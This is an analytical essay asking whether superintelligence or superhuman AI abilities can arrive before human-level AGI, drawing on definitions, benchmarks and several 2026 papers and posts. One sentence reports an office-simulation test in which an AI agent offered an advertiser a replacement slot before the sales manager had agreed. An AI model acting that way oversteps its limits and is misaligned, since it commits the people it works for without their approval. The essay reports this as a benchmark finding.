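# Whether superhuman AI capabilities can arrive before general human-level AI

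## The milestones and the assumption that they come in order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far above human level across virtually all of them. Forecasters usually expect AGI to come first and argue mainly about when it will arrive and how many months or decades later superintelligence will follow.

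The AI systems of late 2026 are hard to place on this path. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

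AI does less well at office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, on simulated workdays of scheduling, emails and requests from colleagues. The best agent got 84.0% of the workdays right at least once in three tries, but only 50.0% all three times. On one workday, as a television programming director, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the criteria for acceptable work, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had handed it in.

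Such a system may not have reached human level yet, or it may have passed human level in some areas and may never be at human level overall. Which description is right depends on what the milestones mean and on whether intelligence has levels at all.

### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed definition. Google DeepMind describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AI to match both the breadth and the depth of a well-educated adult's abilities. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the bar for "full" AGI at top-expert level on essentially every cognitive task, which no single person reaches. A single system that met the more usual bar could, for example, do the jobs of a bookkeeper, a paralegal and a travel agent about as well as the people who hold them now.

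Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argued in 2026 that the choice between such definitions used to matter little. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it would have met all of them at roughly the same time. Because it has improved unevenly, it may meet some definitions long before others. This already shows in public debate, where some people declared AGI achieved in 2025 and others still put it a decade or more away.

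The definition of superintelligence has also shifted. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people in almost every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they outdo any individual at some things, they are not single intellects and do badly at others. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter standard, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. No accepted example of superintelligence exists. *Keep the Future Human* suggests imagining, as a bare minimum, many AGIs, each well beyond the top human expert, running at a hundred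 times human speed and coordinating closely.

A narrow system is built for a single task or domain. The usual example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

Calling a system superhuman requires specifying a task and a baseline, meaning the people it competes with and the time and tools they get. Deep Blue was superhuman at match chess compared with the world champion. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as AI agents. Judged against a standard of no mistakes, the best agent failed at least one of three tries on half the workdays. Compared with the professionals, the average agent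 did better on everything except discretion (knowing what is not one's own to decide, promise or share), where it did no better. The same test can therefore support both the claim that AI is not yet reliable enough for office work and the claim that it is already better than most people at most of that work.

A capability profile lists a system's level on each ability separately instead of adding them up. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, gives separate scores for reading and writing, speed, and other domains that psychologists use to describe human cognition. A profile is jagged when some abilities are above human level and others are below it. The models of 2024 and 2025 had jagged profiles. In the sources that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reviews, they did very well on knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories.

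The gap that matters most for the order of the milestones may be long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal over days or months while choosing the steps, noticing errors and learning on the way. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested the easy end of this range by simulating nine-hour company workdays in which new events kept arriving and some tasks depended on colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them unsupervised, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

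### Where the expected order comes from

Human-level AI must come no later than superintelligence if intelligence is one quantity, so that a single number describes how much of it any system or person has. Call human level $h$ and superintelligence $s$, with $s > h$. Any system that scores at least $s$ also scores at least $h$, so superintelligence cannot arrive before human-level AI. The two could arrive together if progress comes in jumps and a single new model reaches both levels at once.

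The assumption that the milestones come in order does not depend on how fast AI improves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the picture behind it the linear model of intelligence, where "linear" refers to the ranking of intelligence, not to the pace of progress. Even a forecast of explosive growth needs this ranking, because plotting intelligence against time requires measuring it on a single scale. They compare the argument to climbing a mountain, where all hikers who reach the summit pass the three-quarter mark, whatever path they take. They object that intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

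Writers who held the linear picture knew that machines beat people at particular tasks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI performs its one function at human level or better. He still placed it below people because it did so few things, and he expected it to broaden step by step until it matched them. Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that bats interpret sonar better than people and calculators do arithmetic better, but wrote that the deep issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace people in every area.

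That book also contains the standard statement of the sequence. AI starts far below a human baseline, which Bostrom takes to be a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country. At some point a machine roughly matches that adult. It keeps improving until it equals the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and if it improves further, it becomes what he calls strong superintelligence, vastly beyond all of humanity together. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

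Bostrom's question was how long the climb from human parity would take. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, sets out his model as an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The higher the recalcitrance, the less the same effort improves the system. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so its growth drives further growth. He thought the climb was more likely to take minutes to years than decades, though he did not rule out a slower one. Grace did not think the argument held. But the left-hand side of the equation matters for the order of the milestones because it is the growth rate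 of a single quantity, which means that using the equation already assumes the linear model, whatever the values of the other terms.

The feedback idea goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, though his definition covers every intellectual activity.

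Some readers in Grace's group doubted that the milestones would come in order. One argued that a machine would be superintelligent as soon as its quality of thought reached human level, since it would already have its other advantages. Another imagined a takeoff without general intelligence, in which a stock-trading or military system became very good in one critical area and could outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

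The default assumption in 2026 is still that AGI comes before ASI. Genewein and colleagues place the two along a "continuum of machine intelligence" and describe four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling AGI up, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents narrow AI, AGI and ASI as three levels of capability and says that ASI could emerge from an AGI that improves itself.

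If one number described models perfectly, their scores on different tests would rise and fall together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested this with a method psychologists use on people, which finds the single weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, this factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 on, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering.

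The drop is based on very few models, eight in the earlier period and four in the later one, and 64% is still more than the 40 to 60% typical of human test batteries. Some of the agreement probably arises because companies train on overlapping data and try to make each model better at everything. Barres and colleagues found a clearer exception in their office simulation. A broad index of general capability had a correlation of 0.87 with how well agents did on most of the checks, but only 0.30 with how well they kept confidences.

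Even a perfect correlation between abilities would not settle the order, though. Suppose every model that was better at mathematics were also better at managing a project. AI could still reach human level at mathematics ten years before it did at project management, because the correlation only compares models with each other, and human level can be harder to reach in one ability than in another. If we describe AI by a profile of abilities instead of a single number, the short argument still applies to each ability separately, so AI must be as good as people at mathematics before it is better. But the argument no longer establishes any order between mathematics and project management. Whether a mixed profile counts as AGI, or as superintelligence, then depends on the rule used to combine the abilities into one verdict.

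### Three questions in one wording

The question "Can AI be superhuman before it is human-level?" doesn't specify a task or a baseline, and people use it to ask at least three different things.

The question can mean whether AI can beat the best people at one thing before AGI exists. It can, and Deep Blue did so at chess in 1997.

The question can also mean whether AI can beat the best people at many important things, such as proving theorems, writing software and designing drugs, while it still lacks something that an ordinary employee has. Answering that takes evidence from each field, and the answer depends on the human baseline, because one specialist with an afternoon is much easier to beat than a team with a year and the same computers as the AI.

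The question can also mean whether superintelligence can arrive before AGI, and the answer then depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligent system must exceed people in "virtually all domains", so a system with serious gaps does not qualify, however capable it is elsewhere. The same system could well qualify under a definition based only on science and engineering.

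Whether superintelligence can arrive before AGI is a different question from whether narrower superhuman capabilities can, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone who cites chess programs as proof that superintelligence can come first has confused them. So has someone who argues that superintelligence includes general intelligence by definition, and then concludes that nothing drastic can happen until AGI arrives. Even if that definition is good, a jagged system might still transform medicine or warfare before then.

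### Five views

Five positions on the order recur in the debate.

1. AI is already better than any person at some things and worse than most adults at others, so it may go far beyond people without ever passing through a human-level stage.
2. Superintelligence requires general intelligence first, because a system with serious gaps does not qualify as superintelligent and could not do what people expect of a superintelligence.
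3. The two milestones will arrive almost together, because by the time AI closes its last gap it will be far above human level at nearly everything else.
4. Specialised systems that outperform the best experts in their own fields can deliver most of what people want from superintelligence, so nobody needs to build a general one.
5. An AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research comes first, and it then supplies the abilities that are still missing.

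Some of these views are compatible. Someone can think that AI has already surpassed people in some areas, that an AI that does research will close the remaining gaps, and that the two milestones will therefore arrive within months of each other.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Two people can accept every test result of 2026 and still differ over whether superintelligence must cover virtually all domains or only the most important ones, and over how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

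The remaining disagreements are about facts. Long-horizon agency may be a separate ability that lags for years, or it may improve as models get better at everything else. If it lags, people might supply it, or a scaffold might, which is software around a model that gives it memory, tools, plans, checks or copies of itself to work with. Verifiable tasks are those whose results someone can check quickly and reliably. The Riemann proof was one, and the Lean community certified it in a day. People dispute how far success at such tasks carries over to work that takes months to judge. The forecast that an automated AI researcher will come first depends on this more than the other forecasts do, because AI research involves a good deal of both kinds of work.

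## The view that AI is already superhuman without being human-level

Deep Blue fitted the expected order well enough because it only played chess, which made it plainly narrow AI. Language models, by contrast, handle almost any subject, and they do some things better than any person and other things worse than most adults. "Narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" all describe them poorly, so people who hold the first of the five views conclude that the categories are wrong.

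### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued for this view in two lectures in Lisbon. In the published version, *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024), she starts with what she calls the Standard View, in which someone builds AGI, the AGI improves itself, and superintelligence soon follows. She thinks superintelligence could arrive without AGI.

Schneider distinguishes two meanings of general intelligence. In the loose meaning, a general intelligence combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses qualify, and she argues that chatbots do too. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* agrees, on the ground that people began to distinguish "narrow" from "general" AI only when they started using the term AI for programs that did a single task, such as reading handwriting.

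In the other sense, which Schneider calls strict AGI, a system's abilities must be indistinguishable from those of a normal human. Chatbots don't meet this standard, because they invent facts and flatter their users more than normal adults routinely do, and because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can. Schneider calls such systems savants.

Schneider's argument depends more on savants' strengths than on their deficits. Even if engineers fixed every deficit, the system would not be strict AGI, because it would still write ten pages in seconds, and she sees no reason why a designer would "tamp down" that ability just to satisfy a definition. A savant could therefore become superintelligent without ever resembling a person. She doesn't claim that it will, since AI might always reason worse than people about consciousness, emotions or morality. She calls both savants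 and superintelligences "hyperintelligent", and concludes that hyperintelligent AI already exists.

Schneider accepts the common worry that humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligence, so she objects to waiting for a humanlike machine before acting. She warns that people who think strict AGI is a necessary step could miss what is happening "right before our eyes", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel paraphrase as a warning that we might be caught off guard. If a government planned to act only once AI could do everything an ordinary adult can, for example, it would do nothing about a system that broke into computer networks better than any human team but couldn't keep a calendar.

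The warning is sound, but the argument for it works only against the strict definition of human-level AI, and many forecasters use a looser one. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be *at least* as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so no system fails it by being too fast. An AI with a savant's strengths and none of the deficits would easily qualify. To show that AI can also skip human level in this looser sense, someone would have to show that the idea of a human level is flawed.

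### Why there may be no human level to pass

Chilson and Schwitzgebel try to show this. They begin by granting the linear model, on which every system has some overall amount of intelligence. On that model, a system that went from below human level to above it would at some moment equal a person overall, even if it was far better at some things and far worse at others. They compare it to a hiker, who must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit. Schneider would still be right about strict AGI, because the system wouldn't be humanlike.

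The comparison works only if intelligence has something like a height, and they argue that it doesn't. They first object to using human level as a standard. It shifts, because people tend to stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is also human-centred. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, so why aren't apes the standard? People have small working memories, read slowly and can't detect electrical fields in water, so they might not score well on a test of general intelligence designed by another species.

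The most serious objection is that "human level" is also vague. Judging whether a system that is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others has reached human level requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them and combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula, Model X, that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different answer.

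A small example shows how easily this happens. Set the typical adult's score at 100 on every ability, and take a system that scores 300 at mathematics and 40 at managing projects. If $w$ is the weight on mathematics, its overall score is

$$300w + 40(1-w)$$

The system scores 105, above human level, if mathematics gets a quarter of the weight, but 92, below human level, if it gets a fifth. If the formula counts only the weakest ability, on the theory that a bad enough weakness ruins everything else, the system scores 40.

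Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a real quantity that our formulas measure badly, as early thermometers measured temperature badly. If it were, the linear model could still hold. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, so it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no neutral way to list or weigh them. Human vision, for instance, takes extremely complex processing, but they see no clear reason to add it to skill at verbal puzzles and treat the total as a single quantity. IQ tests don't solve this problem, since language models already score above the human average on them and nobody thinks this alone makes the models AGI.

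This is why they think the mountain comparison fails. Surveyors can agree on how high a hiker has climbed without knowing which path the hiker took. But an AI's measured intelligence depends on the formula used, and two equally good formulas can put the same AI on opposite sides of human level.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the terms narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and instead describing human intelligence as "familiar" and AI as "strange", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses combine in patterns people aren't used to. They are wary of calling AI a "savant" because the word recalls an old stereotype of autistic people. The change in terms affects how to interpret an AI's mistakes. If an image classifier takes a strawberry for a toy poodle, someone who thinks of intelligence as a single scale will conclude that the classifier is nowhere near human intelligence. They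 would call this a blind spot, comparable to people's weakness for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of test is no evidence of ability at other kinds.

The objection to measuring intelligence on a single scale is older than their paper. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly compared the usual graph of intelligence, which he found in Bostrom's book, to a scale of loudness in decibels. He pointed out that anyone who pictures intelligence that way finds it very easy to imagine turning it up past the human level.

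### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tests and writes about new models, arrived at a similar description by using them. In April 2025 he gave o3, then OpenAI's newest model, a single prompt asking for marketing slogans, a financial and marketing plan, a logo and a mock website for a mail-order cheese shop. The model produced all of them in under two minutes.

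Mollick also gave o3 an altered version of a well-known riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Mollick's version has no father, and the surgeon says only that she or he *can* operate, so there is nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

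Mollick's post *On Jagged AGI* uses "jagged AGI" to mean AI that outperforms people in enough areas to change how they work and live, but is unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to work out where it can help. The economist Tyler Cowen had just declared o3 to be AGI, but Mollick said he didn't know whether it was.

The models improved quickly after that. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (June 2026), Mollick reported that Claude Fable 5 would work for up to a dozen hours on instructions several pages long. By September, in *The Overhang* (2026), he thought the newest models could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance and the right software. One had reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues, and marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown.

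Mollick's fullest test came in November 2026, when he tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks someone can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he admits, most actual jobs.

Some tests went well on the first attempt. Mollick asked for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, and Fable made a video with a twist ending, using only code. He judged it to be at the level of a human expert working under the same limits. He also asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions. Fable examined the keyboard's two control apps to work out how to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then wrote six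 games.

Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about local governments' planned parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and put the chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor product, so the test doesn't show whether Fable can run the business it planned.

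Fable's failures of taste appeared when Mollick asked it for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted the site to be fun, but the first version was an accurate fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "a brutal slog". When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable gave confident readings without considering what Auden had written about the poem. The final site covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, and neither Mollick nor the other AI models he used to check it found major errors. He thought it would have taken people months. Fable made each correction in minutes, but it had not noticed any of the problems itself.

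Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI. This is one man's opinion, based on tasks he chose, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. His earlier post is still a useful reference point, because any careful reader could see the model's failure in 2025, while only someone who knew what a good course feels like could see the 2026 failure. Mollick himself couldn't always tell whether the AI was weak, its taste was different from his, or he had explained himself badly.

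His conclusion also differs from the philosophers'. The word "almost" implies a threshold that Fable falls just short of, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel say no such threshold exists.

### Whether abilities rise together

Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. But AI models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated.

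Several studies have found a strong general factor like the one in Krakauer's data, a single score that accounts for most of the differences between models. This factor explained 66% of the variation in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found 79% on twelve benchmarks, using a public leaderboard from July 2026.

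Zhu's data allow a harder test, because four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. A plain average of a model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in each of these four, on average. It should have predicted them poorly if such work needed a separate ability, although the eleven included the other three work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure only to 81%, and the single average did better under a different family of prediction methods.

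The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Its evidence includes a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. In 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem opposed, because a benchmark score averages over many questions. It can therefore rank models very consistently without showing which easy questions each model gets wrong.

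The general factor also partly reflects when models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will seem to agree if the sample mixes old and new models. The factor remains strong after correcting for this. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from a set of five benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, and the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 model versions the true drop could be zero.

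Krakauer thinks the factor hides specialisation. After subtracting it, he found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, as if models that were unusually good at one kind of task were worse at another. Subtracting the factor probably creates most of this pattern, because a model's scores above its overall level on some tests must then balance its scores below that level on others. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation should be near −0.25 even if no model is specialised, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

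A better reason to doubt that the factor covers everything people mean by intelligence is that the benchmarks are narrow. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the high correlations as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. None of them tests judgments such as whether a poetry course is dull.

A single number also misses some of the differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number predicted most scores well, but it also cited an analysis with a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that were strong at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a common profile for Claude models at the time. Even a number that captured every difference between models would not refute this view's main claim, because it would compare models only with each other, and a person's mix of abilities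 can be quite different from theirs.

### The order or the terms

People sometimes cite AI's jaggedness as proof that superintelligence can come before AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument can't support this, because if "superintelligence" and "AGI" don't name real levels, one can't come before the other.

They deny that the question has one right answer. Any formula, applied consistently, puts human level first and anything far above it later, though different formulas give different dates. The common definitions give the same order without a formula, because an AI that is far better than people at virtually all tasks is also at least as good as people at most of them, whichever tasks are on the list. The order is therefore logically guaranteed, but it is no longer useful as a forecast, because it doesn't imply a recognisable human-level stage that would warn people of what comes next.

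The more uneven a system's abilities are, the more the choice of formula matters. If the system that scored 300 at mathematics and 40 at managing projects had scored 150 at managing projects instead, every weighting would put it above the typical adult. The terms fail only when a system is above human level in some important abilities and below it in others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as its architecture differs from ours, and that hyperintelligence with gaps is much more likely than superintelligence. Their reason is weak, because a different architecture explains why AI's profile of abilities has a different shape from ours, but not why any part of that profile should stay below human level. A calculator, for example, is built nothing like a brain, yet there is no part of arithmetic where people still outperform it.

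Mollick saw this in 2025, when he wrote that a good enough Jagged AGI might beat people at every task, even the ones it was worst at. His tests since then provide a little evidence for this, since the failures he can find have become subtler. In his November post, he called Jagged AGI a phase. He wrote that he found it exciting but also wondered, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last". Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, highlighted that line in a commentary on the post.

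## The view that superintelligence requires general intelligence first

People who hold the second view can accept all of Mollick's findings but don't think a system with serious gaps could be a superintelligence.

### The containment argument

Under the common definitions, a system that is far above people on virtually all tasks also at least matches them on most, so every superintelligence is also an AGI. If $G$ is the set of possible AGIs, $S$ the set of possible superintelligences, and $t$ the date when the first member of a set arrives, then

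$$S \subseteq G \quad \Rightarrow \quad t_G \le t_S$$

This argument is stronger than the one based on a single scale of intelligence, because it only requires comparing the system with people on each task, without combining the results into an overall score.

The view that superintelligence requires AGI first holds only if both milestones use the same list of tasks and AGI allows at least as many gaps as superintelligence does. Suppose AGI requires matching people on all 100 tasks, while superintelligence requires being far better than people on 97 of them. A system that falls short of people on the other three could then be a superintelligence without being an AGI.

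### Google DeepMind's definitions

Genewein and colleagues choose definitions that meet these conditions easily. They define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, which they expand as "artificial general superintelligence", as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The ASI definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Getting better at Go would not bring AlphaGo closer to ASI.

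Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. By their standard, an ASI would reliably beat these experts and take perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it. A system could work at expert level across a broad range of tasks and still not meet this standard, though they concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

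They don't expect a stage at which AI resembles a typical person. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so they think the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. This is closer to Schneider's savants than their talk of human-level AGI suggests. But they still expect AGI to come before ASI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay that again describes four pathways from AGI to ASI, takes the same position.

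Nor do they say exactly where either threshold lies. They treat intelligence as a continuum and think it is enough that the two milestones are far apart on it. The continuum comes from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of how well a system does on average across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu$$

Here $V_\mu$ is the system's performance on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to what general intelligence means, not as a test.

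The guide and the definition can give different results, because a system can have a high average despite a few terrible scores. A system with serious gaps doesn't count as an ASI, because it must also excel at virtually all tasks.

Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in 2025, but by July 2026 he wasn't convinced that the term was well defined. In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), he said he thought of powerful AI as "a continuum rather than a discrete point". If he is right, nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrives. General intelligence could still come before superintelligence, just as childhood comes before old age although neither has a sharp boundary.

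### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* is much more specific about what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, so each is worth 10 points, and AGI means scoring all 100. They scored two OpenAI models on this scale.

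| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but they do show how quickly a profile can change. GPT-5 gained points in seven of the ten domains, though it made no progress in long-term memory storage. This is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which an employee needs to avoid relearning the job every day. Examples include remembering the gist of a film or continuing to follow a user's correction without being reminded.

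A system can't earn more than 10 points in any domain, however far it surpasses people. The scale therefore can't measure superintelligence, and superhuman ability in one domain can't make up for a deficit in another. A system far above every person in nine domains but with no long-term memory storage would score 90 and would not be an AGI. Yet if nine domains out of ten count as "virtually all", the system would be a superintelligence, and the containment argument would fail.

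Defenders of the argument could answer that nine out of ten is too few. They could also doubt that such a system is possible, since much of what people do with their knowledge and reasoning depends on remembering what happened last week. The second answer is better, but it makes a claim about how abilities depend on each other, which no definition can establish.

### One profile, several verdicts

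Consider an invented system with five abilities, where 100 is the level of a competent professional.

| Ability | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1000 |
| Speed | 1000 |
| Mathematics | 300 |
| Persuasion | 120 |
| Long projects | 40 |

Set AGI at 100 and superintelligence at 200. The verdict then depends on how we combine the five scores.

One option is to take the lowest, which makes sense if neither people nor a scaffold can make up for the weakness. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root:

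$$(1000 \times 1000 \times 300 \times 120 \times 40)^{1/5} \approx 270$$

It penalises weakness more than an ordinary average does, which would be 492 here. Someone who wants only theorems might ignore everything except mathematics.

| Rule | Overall score | AGI (100)? | Superintelligence (200)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ability | 40 | No | No |
| Geometric mean | about 270 | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics alone | 300 | Yes | Yes |

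The system has passed either both milestones or neither, and no rule here puts superintelligence first.

Superintelligence comes before AGI here only if we judge the two by different rules. If we judge AGI by the lowest ability and superintelligence by the geometric mean, this system is a superintelligence that has not yet reached AGI. People switch rules this way when they call a system superintelligent because of its proofs, then deny that it is AGI because it couldn't hold down a job. This can be reasonable, since they may care about completeness when they ask about AGI and about power when they ask about superintelligence. But the surprising order then comes from the tests as much as from the system.

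The geometric mean also lets high scores make up for very low ones. The system's score for long projects could fall from 40 to 9 and its overall score would still be just above 200. Most people would hesitate to call a system superintelligent if it were that bad at completing long projects. Capping each of the original scores at 100 and taking the average, much as *A Definition of AGI* does, gives 88, which is close to AGI but short of it.

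### Skipping the human range

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines both milestones without combining the scores, using an economic model of firms that employ people and AI. Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. In the model, every person or AI has a score for each of several skills, such as coding and writing, and another for coordination, meaning how well they work with others.

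Imas and colleagues compare AI with what people can do together. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing and a writer who scores 1 and 9 have an average profile of 5 and 5, which neither has alone. The set of all profiles that people can reach by such averaging is called the convex hull of human profiles. Minimal AGI is an AI whose profile lies inside this set. A superintelligence dominates the set, meaning it beats the best coder at coding, the best writer at writing, and the best coordinator at coordination.

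Under these definitions, no superintelligence is a minimal AGI, so the containment argument doesn't apply. The question is then whether an improving AI has to pass through the human range before dominating it.

Superintelligence does not require general intelligence first, as a small example economy in the paper shows. The economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing but have the best coordination score, 0.97. Imas and colleagues use looser boundaries for this example. An AI that is equally good at both tasks is a minimal AGI if its task skill is between 1.69 and 9 and its coordination is at least 0.78, the human average, but below 1. It is a superintelligence if its task skill is above 9 and its coordination is above 1.

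The boundary at 1 comes from the way firms grow. If the members of a firm have average coordination $c$, output per member is highest when the firm's size is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

The best size is 6 at a coordination of 0.75 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because every new member makes all the others more productive.

Now suppose an AI's coordination stays at 0.5 while its task skill rises to 12. It is better than everyone at coding and writing, and Imas and colleagues call such an AI "supercompetent". If its coordination then passes 1, the AI becomes a superintelligence without ever having been a minimal AGI, because its task skill exceeded the human range before its coordination reached that range. An AI that became very good at coordination first and at the tasks later could also skip minimal AGI.

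Such an AI may not have skipped AGI in the usual sense. If AGI means being *at least* as good as the average person, the AI reached it when its coordination passed 0.78 and became a superintelligence only later, at 1. AGI still comes first if it is a minimum standard, but a system can skip it if it is a range that can be overshot. Schneider's strict AGI is such a range, so her savants can skip it.

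Current AI may be on the first of these routes. Imas and colleagues write that models are beginning to match or exceed people in many domains but are still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite 2025 research in which teams of language-model agents failed 41 to 87% of their tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or didn't check the work properly.

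### Whether the order matters

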